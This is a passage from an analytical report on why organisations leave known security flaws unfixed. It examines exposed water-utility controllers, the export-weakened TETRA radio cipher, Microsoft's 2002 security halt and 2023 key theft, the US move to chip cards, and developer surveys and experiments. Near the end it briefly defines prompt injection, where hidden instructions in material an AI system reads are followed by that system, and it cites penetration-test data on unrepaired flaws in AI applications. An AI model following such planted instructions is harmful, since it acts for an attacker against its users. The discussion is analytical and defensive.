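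The installed base doesn't explain this gap well, because changing a password doesn't require anyone else to buy new equipment. The manufacturer, Unitronics, could have made every customer choose a password during installation, and it changed its software to deal with the default password within weeks of the attacks.

Responsibility was less clear. In March 2023, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, backed by water industry associations. They argued that the agency had exceeded its authority and imposed costs small utilities would struggle to meet. A court suspended the requirement in July, and the EPA withdrew it in October, about a month before the attack on Aliquippa. Inspections might not have come in time to prevent that attack, but the dispute left no national inspection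 requirement.

Controllers remained exposed despite the warnings. Hackers targeted at least 30 municipal water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July 2026, and Michigan and five other states then reported similar attacks, according to *How hackers attack municipal water systems* (Akoto, 2026). Reports differ on how far the attackers got. Akoto writes that they tried to break in, while *CISA warns hackers are increasingly targeting US water systems after Minnesota attack* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they knocked out controllers at more than 30 systems. *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (Associated Press, 2026) cites an official who said that all nine affected systems in Michigan were operating safely.

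It is also unclear who carried out the attacks. *Cyberattacks on Minnesota water systems investigated as officials warn about Iranian hackers* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that investigators were still looking for the source. *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks* (DiMolfetta, 2026) noted that a memo to the water industry mentioned Iran but gave no direct evidence of its involvement. A headline in *Crypto-Gram* (Schneier, 2026), however, attributed the attacks to Iran.

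After the Minnesota attacks, CISA advised taking the exposed equipment off the internet. That would block many remote attackers, whether a controller had a default password or a more complicated flaw. But Udinmwen (2026) reports in *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* that hundreds of water controllers were still reachable from the internet in November 2026. Contractors may have connected most of them without the utilities realising, in which case the utilities wouldn't know that the advice applied to them.

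The 42% in Udinmwen's title, which is a share of the flaws rather than of the controllers or attacks, shows that patching alone can't solve the problem. Udinmwen also reports that attackers often don't exploit complicated flaws, so a utility could prevent many intrusions without waiting for a patch.

### A radio cipher weakened for export

Police forces, ambulance services, ports and railways in many countries use TETRA, a 1995 radio standard from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). It offers several ciphers for scrambling speech and data. European police and emergency services could use one called TEA2. Many commercial and foreign buyers got TEA1, which was weak enough to satisfy export controls.

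TEA1 starts with an 80-bit key but reduces it to 32 bits before encrypting anything. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so 80 bits allow about 1.2 × 10²⁴ keys and 32 bits only about 4.3 billion. A computer trying a million keys per second would need about 38 billion years to try every 80-bit key, but only about 72 minutes to try every 32-bit key.

ETSI kept the ciphers secret, which made the weakness hard for buyers to discover. Midnight Blue, a Dutch security firm, recovered them from a radio and published its findings as TETRA:BURST in July 2023, after privately warning governments, manufacturers and users for more than 18 months. ETSI rejected the word "backdoor" but said export rules had determined the strength of the encryption.

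Government restriction is therefore a separate cause. The designers knew how to make a stronger cipher and supplied one to European police at about the same time. The two groups of customers differed mainly in what the rules allowed them to buy, so neither schedule pressure nor the cost of the technology explains why one group got a weaker cipher. Governments had a reason to restrict strong encryption, which would also protect the radios of hostile states and criminals. But the railways and power companies that bought TEA1 carried the risk, an externality much like those in the economic models.

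Export policy created the gap in TEA1, and secrecy and the difficulty of changing installed equipment helped to keep it open. A paper that Schneier quotes dates the end of US export controls on strong encryption to 1999. European rules had their own history, but TEA1 was still in use more than 20 years later. Radios and base stations on a network need a cipher that they all support, so changing it can mean reprogramming or replacing many of them. Customers who didn't know about the weakness also had no reason to pay for the change.

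ETSI had already introduced newer ciphers in 2022, and after the disclosure it agreed to publish the algorithms. To compensate for the disclosed weaknesses, it also recommended adding a layer of end-to-end encryption between the speakers' radios. In August 2025, Midnight Blue reported that one version of this layer, which it had extracted from a Sepura radio, reduced a 128-bit key to 56 bits. Schneier (2025) covered the findings in *Crypto-Gram* under the heading "Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios".

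A 56-bit key is almost 17 million times harder to guess than a 32-bit one, but it has been too weak for decades. In 1998, a purpose-built machine costing less than $250,000 found one in under three days. Midnight Blue could not establish how many agencies used the weakened version or whether they knew about it. Some may have followed ETSI's advice and bought a second deliberately weakened cipher.

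### The defence that availability and safety come first

Operators of physical systems often argue that their equipment has to work every time, and that a security check can fail at the wrong moment. If a device at the rear of a train rejected a genuine brake command because of a missing key, it could cause the kind of accident it exists to prevent. Installing a patch may mean shutting down a plant, and a police officer whose radio has the wrong encryption key may be unable to call for help.

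For trains, the argument justifies the original decision, because an insecure emergency brake was much better than none. The regulator could point to 26 accidents that the devices might have prevented, and there was no known attack on the radio link.

It is a weaker reason to leave authentication out of later models, because railroads already have a procedure for a failed link. Under the 1997 rule, a train must slow to 30 miles per hour after 16 minutes and 30 seconds without communication. On the steepest routes, it also needs another way to brake from the rear, such as an extra locomotive. Railroads could treat a missing key the same way, though this would cause some delays. They had predicted that the speed limit itself would cause costly delays, but the regulator thought their estimates were too high, partly because Canada had used a stricter limit for years without such problems.

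The defence is strongest for old controllers in plants that run continuously. Replacing one may require a shutdown, and an untested change could damage equipment or injure workers. In that case, separating the network until planned maintenance is a reasonable compromise.

The argument for leaving known security gaps open is weaker at water utilities. If a small utility takes a controller off the internet, it may have to send someone to a pumping station at night. But it can keep remote access behind a stronger login, and attacks also interrupt service. In December 2023, an attack on a Unitronics controller left more than 150 households in the west of Ireland without water for about two days. Michigan's systems kept operating safely in 2026, which supports the claim that backups and manual control can limit the harm, but utilities still don't need to keep default passwords.

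Availability does not explain TEA1's weakness either. Its users still had to distribute 80-bit keys and keep every radio up to date, so they had the same practical burden as users of a stronger cipher and the same risk of losing contact when a key was wrong.

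## Cases where security changed the schedule: Microsoft and payment cards

People usually investigate a security gap after something has gone wrong, so the record consists mostly of failures. In a hypothetical set of 100 software projects, 80 are under heavy deadline pressure and 20 suffer a serious break-in. Rushed projects make up 16 of the 20 that were broken into and 64 of the other 80, which is 80% of each group, so haste made no difference. An investigator who studied only the 20 break-ins would see that most of those projects were rushed and might wrongly conclude that haste causes break-ins.

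Statisticians call this selection bias. One way to reduce it is to look for cases where the same organisation or industry behaved differently at different times. Microsoft stopped work on Windows for a security review in 2002, but about 20 years later it left an old signing key in use. American shops and banks put off chip payment cards for years and then adopted them quickly.

### Microsoft stops work on Windows in 2002

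In 2001, two worms (programs that spread by themselves), Code Red and Nimda, attacked computers running Microsoft's web server, IIS. The research firm Gartner then advised companies hit by both to look for alternatives to IIS immediately. Redmond Channel Partner's *Gartner* (2001) quotes a Gartner analyst complaining that IIS patches arrived "almost weekly". eWeek's *Gartner Recommends Against Microsoft IIS* reports that an insurance underwriter had already begun charging IIS users up to 15% more, though no other insurer said it would follow.

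Microsoft called Gartner's advice extreme and replied that Nimda had not hurt customers who had installed every patch. If so, the customers who were hurt had themselves left a known gap open. But Gartner counted constant patching as part of the cost of using IIS, so Microsoft could lose business even over flaws it had already fixed.

A very large customer, the US Air Force, also complained. Its chief information officer, John Gilligan, controlled a technology budget of $6 billion a year. Acohido (2002) reported in *Air Force seeks better security from Microsoft* that Gilligan told Microsoft's executives the Air Force would take its business to whoever offered better security. Gilligan had taken the job only in November 2001, and the article does not date the meetings, so his threat may have come too late to influence the first decision.

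Some people at Microsoft were already pushing for change. In the company's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), security engineer Michael Howard recalls that the team behind .NET, a set of programming tools, paused development in late 2001 to look for security bugs. That December, Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman. *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security* (Thurrott, 2002) traces the wider programme to another executive's reaction to an embarrassing flaw in Universal Plug and Play, a Windows feature for finding nearby devices.

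In January 2002, Gates told all employees that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". This was Microsoft's third security initiative in a year, and Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, gave it better odds than the first two because it came from the top executive. Even so, a Microsoft manager quoted in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Untold Story Behind Security Development Lifecycle* recalls that people at first thought halting Windows development was "a ridiculous idea".

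Microsoft halted development anyway. In July 2002, Gates wrote that more than 8,500 engineers had stopped development work, according to Reuters (2002). He had expected the halt to last 30 days, but it took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million. Microsoft (2003) gave larger figures of more than 11,000 engineers and 10 weeks, perhaps because it counted training and testing outside the main halt. The work also delayed Windows Server 2003, which went on sale in April 2003.

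The cost was less than 0.5% of Microsoft's yearly revenue of about $28 billion. A smaller company, or one with no other products to sell, would have found a two-month halt much harder to sustain.

### What the halt changed

Engineers learned to list the ways an attacker might approach each part of Windows, and this exercise turned up half of the bugs they found. Most of these bugs were probably unknown before, so the halt is only partly a case of a company closing known gaps. The change to default settings is a clearer case. Microsoft had usually switched a feature on if any customer might want it, which left many people running its web server, IIS, without realising it. In Windows Server 2003, it turned off or restricted more than 20 services, including IIS.

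Microsoft also found a compromise on backward compatibility. Its developers wanted to remove some old features that customers still relied on. Instead, they switched the features off by default and warned that later versions would drop them. Customers who needed a feature could turn it on, and everyone else was safer.

Microsoft's own counts suggest that the review worked. Windows 2000 Server needed 40 security bulletins rated critical or important in its first 320 days on sale, and Windows Server 2003 needed 9, a fall of 78%. eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* later reported 62 bulletins against 24, a fall of 61%. IIS had one bulletin in two years, for a component that was off by default.

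These counts have several weaknesses as evidence. One bulletin can cover several flaws, and Microsoft decided when to issue one. Microsoft had no formal severity ratings when Windows 2000 came out, so it rated that product's bulletins retrospectively. The review also missed serious flaws, including a critical one affecting Windows Server 2003 that Microsoft patched in July 2003. The Blaster worm soon used the same flaw against older versions of Windows.

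Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, call the results encouraging but say it was "premature" to draw firm conclusions. Their caution makes their account more credible because both worked on the programme. They also write that the halts disrupted the product teams' plans and schedules, and so would have been much harder without active support from top management.

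### The signing key that stayed in use

When someone logs in to an online service, the service issues a token, a digital pass that lets the user read mail without entering the password again. The service signs each token with a secret key, and its other computers accept any token with a valid signature. Anyone who steals the key can make tokens in other people's names. Companies limit this danger by regularly replacing, or "rotating", their keys so that a stolen key stops working.

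In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The main public account is *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents.

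Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It rotated keys automatically for business customers, but manually and infrequently for consumer accounts. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process, it stopped rotating the consumer keys. It had no system to warn staff that a key was getting old. The Board concluded that the 2016 key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had continued the manual rotation, finished automating it, or set up such a warning.

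Microsoft stopped the rotation to prevent another outage, much as operators of trains and industrial plants put availability first. The risk of an outage could justify a pause of a few weeks, but the company already had automatic rotation running in its business system, so it knew how to remove the conflict between security and availability. The Board blamed the company's failure to prioritize automating the rotation.

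The attackers also needed a flaw Microsoft didn't know about. A consumer key should have opened only consumer mailboxes, but Microsoft had not properly updated the software that told the two kinds of key apart. Without that mistake, the intruders could not have reached the State Department's mailboxes. The break-in therefore did more damage than anyone at Microsoft could have expected from the old key alone.

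The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion, using an alarm it had built from detailed access logs. Microsoft supplied those logs only to customers who paid for a premium licence. By the end of the review, Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key. It had published a probable explanation in September 2023 but soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part. It did not correct the statement until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board.

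The Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said the company had drifted from Gates's 2002 instruction. It also compared Microsoft with other cloud companies, which makes "culture" a less vague explanation. Google had rebuilt its login system after Chinese hackers broke into it in 2009, and now recorded most tokens it issued so that it could recognise forgeries. Amazon and Oracle used designs that limited what one stolen key could do. All four companies were competing for the same customers, so competition alone does not explain Microsoft's weaker protection. However, Microsoft had an older system to replace, which it had designed more than 20 years earlier, and the Board learned about the rivals' systems largely from the rivals themselves.

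### An engineer's warnings before the SolarWinds attacks

The Board found no document in which someone weighed rotating the key against launching a product. A ProPublica investigation from June 2024 comes closer to showing such a choice, although it relies heavily on one former employee's memory.

Andrew Harris, who worked on a Microsoft team that responded to attacks on important customers, found a weakness in Active Directory Federation Services while investigating a 2016 break-in. Customers ran this software on their own servers so that staff could log in once and use many cloud programs. An intruder who controlled such a server could steal its signing key, forge login tokens and enter the customer's cloud accounts almost unnoticed.

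The Microsoft centre that handled reports of security flaws declined to act because an attacker would first have to break into the customer's server. This was somewhat reasonable, since an intruder with that much control can already do great damage. But customers had moved data to the cloud partly because they believed it was safer than their own servers.

Harris proposed an interim repair, which was to tell customers to turn off the single login. He says that a product manager gave him several reasons for refusing:

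- A public warning would alert attackers to the weakness.
- Federal employees had to log in with smart cards, and these would stop working for cloud services.
- Angering the government could cost Microsoft a multibillion-dollar Pentagon contract for cloud computing.
- Logging in once was an advantage over Okta, a competitor whose customers had to log in twice.

The first two arguments concern security and compatibility, and the other two are commercial. Harris recalls the manager calling the refusal "a business decision, not a technical one". Other former employees described similar incentives. One said people working on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, earned promotions for new features but not for fixing security bugs.

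Two outside companies publicised the weakness, CyberArk in 2017 and Mandiant in March 2019. Harris left in August 2020. Four months later, news broke that Russian government hackers had entered many American networks, often through altered updates to software made by SolarWinds. In some cases, they then used the weakness Harris had described to reach cloud data. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that this happened in 15%, or nine, of the 60 cases the company had identified by then.

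Harris now works for CrowdStrike, which competes with Microsoft, and the product manager did not return ProPublica's calls. Three former colleagues remembered Harris complaining about the decision at the time, and a New York Police Department official confirmed that Harris had warned him. These accounts support Harris's claim that he raised the problem, but the evidence for the commercial reasons is mostly his own account.

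Microsoft did not dispute the findings. It said it had reviewed the issue several times and that its assessment "was aligned with the industry consensus". A CyberArk researcher's account partly supports this, as he said colleagues at other companies had asked him what the big deal was. Smith also told Congress that the attackers had exploited no vulnerability in a Microsoft product. The truth of that claim depends on whether a design that lets a thief forge tokens counts as a vulnerability.

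Immediately after the attack, Microsoft advised customers to turn off the single login, as Harris had proposed three years earlier. The Pentagon contract was still in dispute and Okta was still a competitor, so the commercial objections had not obviously gone away. The main change was public knowledge that attackers were using the weakness. The same thing happened with the Predator's video, where officials had known about the gap for years and acted within months of proof that an enemy was exploiting it.

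### What Microsoft changed after 2023

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, after the email theft but before the Board's report. After the report, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to "do security" if it conflicted with another priority. In May 2024, the company tied part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security, which addressed the complaint about promotions, at least for those executives.

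By September 2024, about 15 months after discovering the theft, Microsoft was automatically rotating the keys for consumer and business accounts and storing them in protected hardware, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. Microsoft had left the same work unfinished for years, which suggests that low priority had delayed it more than technical difficulty had.

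The wider programme has taken longer. In April 2025, according to SecurityWeek, Microsoft said that 5 of its 28 objectives were nearly complete and 11 had made significant progress. The other 12 were further behind. Microsoft's *Advancing security with Windows and Surface* (2025) put the effort at the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, several times the number of people involved in the 2002 halt. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) warns that attackers now use the most capable AI models to find and exploit flaws faster.

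All these reports come from Microsoft, and they mostly measure work done, not attacks prevented. In July 2025, hackers broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after its first patch failed to close the flaw completely. This doesn't show that the programme failed, because nobody knows how many other attacks it stopped. Board member Joyce (2024) credits Microsoft with significant effort to repair old systems in *Cyber Safety Review Board*, a comment on the Board's report. But the US government dismissed the Board's members in January 2025, so the Board never examined what Microsoft did next.

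### Chip cards in the United States

The data on a payment card's magnetic stripe doesn't change between purchases, so anyone who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip uses a stored secret key to calculate a new code for each purchase, so a thief who records one code can't reuse it.

French banks had put chips in their cards by the early 1990s, and British shops and banks switched in the mid-2000s. The United States still relied on the magnetic stripe in 2012, when it had about a quarter of the world's card spending and nearly half of the fraud losses. There were economic reasons for the delay. American shops could cheaply check each card with the bank over a telephone line, which caught some fraud without a chip, and the research firm Javelin estimated that converting to chips would cost more than $8 billion, mostly for new shop terminals.

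The shops would have paid for most of those terminals, but the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when someone used a counterfeit copy in a shop. A bank that issued chip cards got little protection from them in shops that read only the stripe. Early buyers on the railways likewise pay for security they can't yet use.

No law required banks or shops to switch to chip cards, but in August 2011 Visa announced a change in who would pay for counterfeit card fraud, and the other large card networks followed. From October 2015, the shop or its bank would bear the loss if the customer's bank had issued a chip card and the shop could read only the stripe. In other cases the issuing bank would generally still pay.

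Most shops missed the date. In September 2015, Visa counted about 392,000 American locations that accepted chip cards, fewer than one in ten. Some of the others had bought terminals but were waiting for the card companies to certify them. By December 2018, Visa counted 3.1 million locations, about two thirds of the total. It reported that losses from counterfeit cards at shops that had converted were 76% lower than in September 2015. Part of that fall may reflect criminals moving to shops that still used the stripe.

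Criminals also moved online, where a buyer types in the card number and the chip does nothing. The Federal Reserve's payments study gives these estimates of fraud on American cards:

| Type of fraud | 2015 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion | Down 21% |
| Remote, mostly online | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion | Up 34% |
| Total | $7.08 billion | $7.48 billion | Up 6% |

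Total fraud rose even though the chips worked as intended. Some of the increase would have happened anyway because online shopping was growing quickly, and total fraud might have been even higher without chips. The figures support the economic prediction that moving a loss to the party able to prevent it closes the security gap, but they also show that closing one gap may reduce total harm by less than the harm prevented at that gap.

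In late 2013, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target. The theft may also have helped, because it made banks and shops more willing to spend money on chips. But Visa had set its date two years earlier, so the theft cannot explain the original plan.

The card networks gave petrol stations until October 2017 to convert the card readers on their pumps to accept chips, then extended the date to October 2020 and again to April 2021. Many pumps kept reading stripes long after the shops beside them had converted. The networks allowed the extra time because converting a pump costs much more than replacing a shop terminal. The delay is consistent with liability driving the decision, but the comparison can't separate the effect of liability from that of cost.

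### What differed between acting and waiting

| Decision | Harm that people could see | Who stood to lose by waiting | Instruction from above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows, 2002 | Two large worm outbreaks | Microsoft, if customers left | Gates's memo | Development stopped for about two months |
| Single login, 2017 to 2020 | No known attack using it on this scale | Mainly customers | None reported | No general warning until after the attack |
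| Consumer keys, 2021 to 2023 | An outage caused by rotation | Mainly customers | None reported | The old key stayed valid |
| Microsoft after the 2023 theft | Stolen government email | Microsoft, after public criticism | Nadella's instruction | Automatic rotation by September 2024 |
| Chip cards before the 2011 announcement | Years of counterfeit fraud | Mainly banks, not shops | None | Very few chip terminals |
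| Chip cards after October 2015 | Counterfeit fraud and the Target theft | Whoever had not converted | Card networks' rule | Most shops converted within about three years |

Visible attacks came before both of Microsoft's changes of direction, but such attacks were not always enough to prompt a change. Shops kept their old terminals through years of visible counterfeit card fraud because somebody else usually covered the losses. The cases fit better with the idea that organisations act when whoever can close the gap expects to suffer from leaving it open.

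An executive's order can lead a company to change its schedule for security, because managers then answer for security as well as for new features. The effect may fade, however. Former employees told ProPublica that Microsoft's product teams became more responsive after Gates's memo but that the security centre later lost influence.

Competition pushed Microsoft towards better security in 2001 and away from it in 2017. In 2001, customers who had watched the worms spread could threaten to buy a different web server. In 2017, when Microsoft was competing with Okta, customers could see that one login was more convenient than two but could not easily see the danger. This fits Anderson's argument about buyers who can't judge quality. It also fits his prediction that firms take more risks while a market is still open, since Microsoft dominated desktop software in 2002 but was trying to catch up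 with Amazon in cloud computing in 2017.

Six decisions are too few to test these explanations properly. Even if each of four causes were either present or absent, there would be 16 possible combinations, and the causes tended to occur together. In 2002, Microsoft had the worms, the customer complaints and the memo within a few months, so nobody can say whether two of them would have been enough. Four of the six decisions also come from one company, and they are famous partly because of the attacks that surrounded them.

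The card evidence best supports a causal claim, because the networks announced the date of a liability change four years ahead and a very large number of separate businesses responded. The Microsoft cases show that a large company can stop work for security and survive the delay, but they are weaker evidence of what makes a company do so. Better evidence would come from companies that postponed a product over a known gap before anyone had attacked it, as AI developers have sometimes done with models they considered risky. Most such decisions leave no public record, because companies have little reason to announce a delay that customers never noticed.

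## Surveys, field measurements and experiments on developers

Anonymous surveys of decision-makers are one way to learn about release decisions that leave no public record. In August 2025, Checkmarx, which sells software for finding flaws in code, announced that 81% of organisations knowingly ship vulnerable code.

### What organisations say about shipping vulnerable code

The market research firm Censuswide ran the survey for Checkmarx. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the respondents were 514 chief information security officers, 501 application security managers and 504 developers in the United States and eight other countries. The 81% includes everyone who said their company did this sometimes or often.

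The figure is therefore a share of people, not of companies. It also puts a firm that sometimes leaves a trivial flaw in an internal tool in the same group as one that regularly ships serious flaws in banking software.

Answers also depend on the respondent's job. Checkmarx's *Just Launched*, a summary of its 2026 survey, reports that 11% of security chiefs said their organisation had gone a year without a breach, but only 1% of application security managers said the same. In another survey, described in Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), 57% of top executives said their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, compared with 15% of the staff who do the repairs.

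Checkmarx has published a figure similar to the 81% every year since 2024, starting with 91% in its *The Future of Application Security 2024* (2024). The research firm Enterprise Strategy Group (ESG) released results from an older survey with Veracode, which, like Checkmarx, sells code-checking software. Security Magazine covered those results in *Survey reveals nearly 50% of organizations knowingly push vulnerable software* (2020). Synopsys (2020), also a vendor, published results from what appears to be the same survey.

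| Survey | Respondents | Knowingly release vulnerable code | Give a deadline as a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESG, 2020 | 378 | Nearly half, regularly | 54% |
| Checkmarx, 2024 | 1,504 | 91% | A top-three reason in every role |
| Checkmarx, 2025 | 1,519 | 81%, sometimes or often | 38% |
| Checkmarx, 2026 | 2,350 | 75%, sometimes or often | 27% |

The fall from 91% to 81% probably reflects a narrower definition, not a real decline. Cybersecurity Dive compares the 81% with about two thirds in 2024, so the 91% probably also includes people who said their company rarely did it. On the narrower definition, the share rose in 2025 and fell in 2026.

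The deadline figures are also hard to compare from year to year, and they combine different kinds of deadlines. In 2024, Checkmarx counted "a business, feature, or security-related deadline" as one reason, so someone who left a minor flaw in place to deliver an urgent security patch on time would give the same answer as someone rushing out a new feature.

Deadlines were not the most common reason for shipping known flaws in 2026. *Survey Surfaces Depth of DevSecOps Crisis in the Age of AI* reports that respondents also said they had trusted existing protections (compensating controls) to limit the danger, or had hoped that nobody would discover the flaw (30%). In 2024, some respondents said the flaw wasn't critical or that they would fix it in a later release. *Sell First, Fix Later* models this policy of fixing flaws after release.

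Checkmarx benefits when these figures are alarming, and some of its categories exaggerate the problem. Checkmarx's *95% of CISOs Pressured to Suppress or Delay Compliance-Related Security Issues* (2026) combines suppression and delay in one percentage, though postponing a report by a week is much less serious than burying it. The same release reports that companies whose code is at least 81% AI-generated are far more likely to ship known flaws than companies where the share is 20% or less (47% against 14%). But a company in a hurry might both use more AI and skip more repairs, so this doesn't show that AI-written code causes the difference.

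Hala Assal and Sonia Chiasson surveyed 123 software developers in North America for *"Think secure from the beginning"* (2019). The survey is more useful for explaining why companies ship known flaws than for estimating how often they do. Most of the developers cared about security, and the obstacles often came from a lack of support or process in their organisations, which makes individual carelessness a less likely explanation. However, the sample was small, and developers have a reason to blame their employers.

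### How long known flaws stay open

Records from security scanners don't depend on what people are willing to admit. Many studies use CISA's list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. An organisation whose scanner has found one of these flaws has been warned about it.

Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches covers more than 13,000 organisations. Those organisations fully repaired only 26% of the listed flaws found on their systems, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*. The median time to a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. Over the same period, exploited flaws rose from 20% to 31% of attackers' known initial entry points.

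The security company Qualys supplied repair data for Verizon's report. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives a median repair time of 9 days, which had not changed. This median and Verizon's probably measure different things. Qualys appears to count each affected computer separately, whereas Verizon counts a flaw as fully repaired only once no affected computers are left. If a flaw affects 1,000 computers, a company might repair half of them in 9 days but need 43 days to reach the last one.

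Qualys found that 35% of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% the year before. The number of cases had grown from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years, and organisations couldn't keep up even though they repaired more than ever. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data end in October 2025, before the surge in attackers using AI to find flaws, so that surge can't explain the backlog.

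None of the five candidate causes fully covers a shortage of repair capacity. A security team that can repair 100 flaws a month and receives 150 will leave 50 open, even if it has no launch date to meet and understands its attackers perfectly. Cost partly explains the shortage, because the company could hire more people, but there may be no one who looked at any of the 50 flaws and decided to accept it.

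Abbasi argues that more staff and better tools can't close the gap and that companies need automated repair, which Qualys sells. His data weaken the argument, because a minority of organisations consistently do better by patching likely targets before CISA lists them.

The number of flaws to fix is also a poor excuse for leaving some simple gaps open. Verizon found that only 23% of outside suppliers whose cloud accounts let users log in with just a password fully corrected the problem. Correcting half of the cases of weak passwords and wrongly set permissions took nearly eight months. Most of these fixes are changes to settings, as with the 33 login accounts at the missile-defence site.

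Official deadlines seem to help. Since late 2021, CISA has required federal civilian agencies to repair the flaws on its list of known exploited vulnerabilities by set dates, while for everyone else the list is only advice. The security-ratings company Bitsight found in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (2024) that federal agencies met the dates more often than other organisations. Across all organisations, the median repair took 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for others. Listed flaws may be repaired faster partly because they are more dangerous and get more publicity. Bitsight's times are much longer than Verizon's, perhaps because Bitsight scans organisations from the outside, including many that don't pay for a scanner of their own.

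### Unrepaired flaws in AI applications

Cobalt, a company paid to test customers' systems by attacking them, reports that its customers had fixed 38% of the high-risk flaws found in applications built on AI models. That was up from 21% a year earlier but still the lowest rate for any type of test. The typical customer fixes 86% of its high-risk flaws of all kinds.

Cobalt sells the tests and recommends more of them, and its customers are not a random sample of companies. The independent Cyentia Institute analysed the results, but Cobalt supplied the data. The 38% and 86% are calculated differently, because one is a share of flaws and the other describes a typical organisation. AI applications are also newer, so their owners may have had less time to fix flaws.

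In Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, the company's chief technology officer blames flaws inside the AI models, which customers often can't fix themselves. Responsibility would then be divided, since the supplier can repair the model but the customer is exposed until it does. Security executives quoted in CSO Online's *Pen tests show AI security flaws far more severe than legacy software* (2026) say that several departments often share an AI project. They also say that programmers have no standard fix for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads and the system follows them.

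Customers took an average of 19 days to fix the serious flaws that they did fix, according to Cobalt's *State of LLM Application Security Report*. Cobalt concludes that they fixed the easy ones and left the rest. This is plausible, but customers may also have fixed the flaws they considered most dangerous.

### Whether disclosure and competition speed up patches

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Ashish Arora and colleagues studied how long vendors took to release patches. They used records from CERT, an American centre that collected reports of flaws, and from the security website SecurityFocus.

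By one estimate, making a flaw public makes a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Suppose a vendor has a 1% chance each day of releasing a patch for a secret flaw. It would take about 69 days for half of such flaws to be patched. If disclosure raised the daily chance to 2.5%, it would take about 27 days.

Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones. Disclosure was not random, and people may have published some flaws because a patch was nearly ready, which would exaggerate the effect of disclosure. The researchers found similar results in a second data set.

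The result fits Anderson's account of buyers who can't judge security, because publicity changes what customers can see. It also matches what happened with the Predator's video and Microsoft's single login.

The study of competition by Arora, Forman and colleagues suggests two reasons why a vendor patches faster when other vendors share its flaw. Customers can compare it with a rival that has already patched. Also, when any of these vendors releases a patch, even a vendor in a different market, the patch reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then exploit it in the other vendors' products.

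Disclosure can also help attackers. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang found that attacks jumped when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, then gradually declined. Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw, and customers who install it late are exposed. Faster patches from vendors therefore help less if customers take 43 days to install them everywhere.

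### Experiments on password storage

Alena Naiakshina and colleagues tested whether programmers protect passwords without being told to. A well-built website stores a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the result of a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. The site also adds a random number, called a salt, so that two people with the same password get different hashes. The best hashing methods are deliberately slow, so a thief needs a lot of computing time to guess passwords one after another.

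*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 20 computer science students to write the registration system for a university social network. The researchers told ten students to store passwords securely. The other ten believed the study was about how easy certain programming tools were to use, and none of them stored the passwords securely.

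*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018) extended the experiment to 40 students. Of the 20 who received the instruction, 14 at least attempted secure storage, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not receive it. If the instruction had made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about once in 4,000 experiments.

Many students said they would have protected the passwords if they had been working for a company. *"If you want, I can store the encrypted password"* (2019) tested this with 43 freelance programmers, hired online by researchers posing as a small company. The researchers offered about half the programmers €100 and the rest €200, and asked about half of each group to store the passwords securely.

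Eighteen freelancers first delivered systems that stored passwords as plain text. Three of them had been asked for secure storage, and the other 15 had received no security instruction. The researchers then asked all 18 to make their systems secure.

The higher fee had no statistically significant effect, but the groups were too small to rule out a real one. If doubling the pay had raised the share of secure systems from 40% to 60%, an experiment of this size would have detected it at most about a quarter of the time. The researchers also varied the total fee rather than offering a bonus only for a secure system, which might have worked. The result is therefore weak evidence about promotion incentives like those at Microsoft.

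Asking for security was not enough to get good security either. By the end, the researchers had asked most of the 43 freelancers for secure storage at least once, but only 12 used bcrypt or PBKDF2, two slow methods suitable for passwords. Ten used MD5, an outdated and very fast hash. Eight used Base64, which only rewrites text in another alphabet, so anyone can reverse it in seconds.

In 2020, Naiakshina and colleagues repeated the experiment with programmers employed by German companies. These programmers did better than the students and freelancers, but the instruction still made a significant difference.

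### Where these methods agree with the audits

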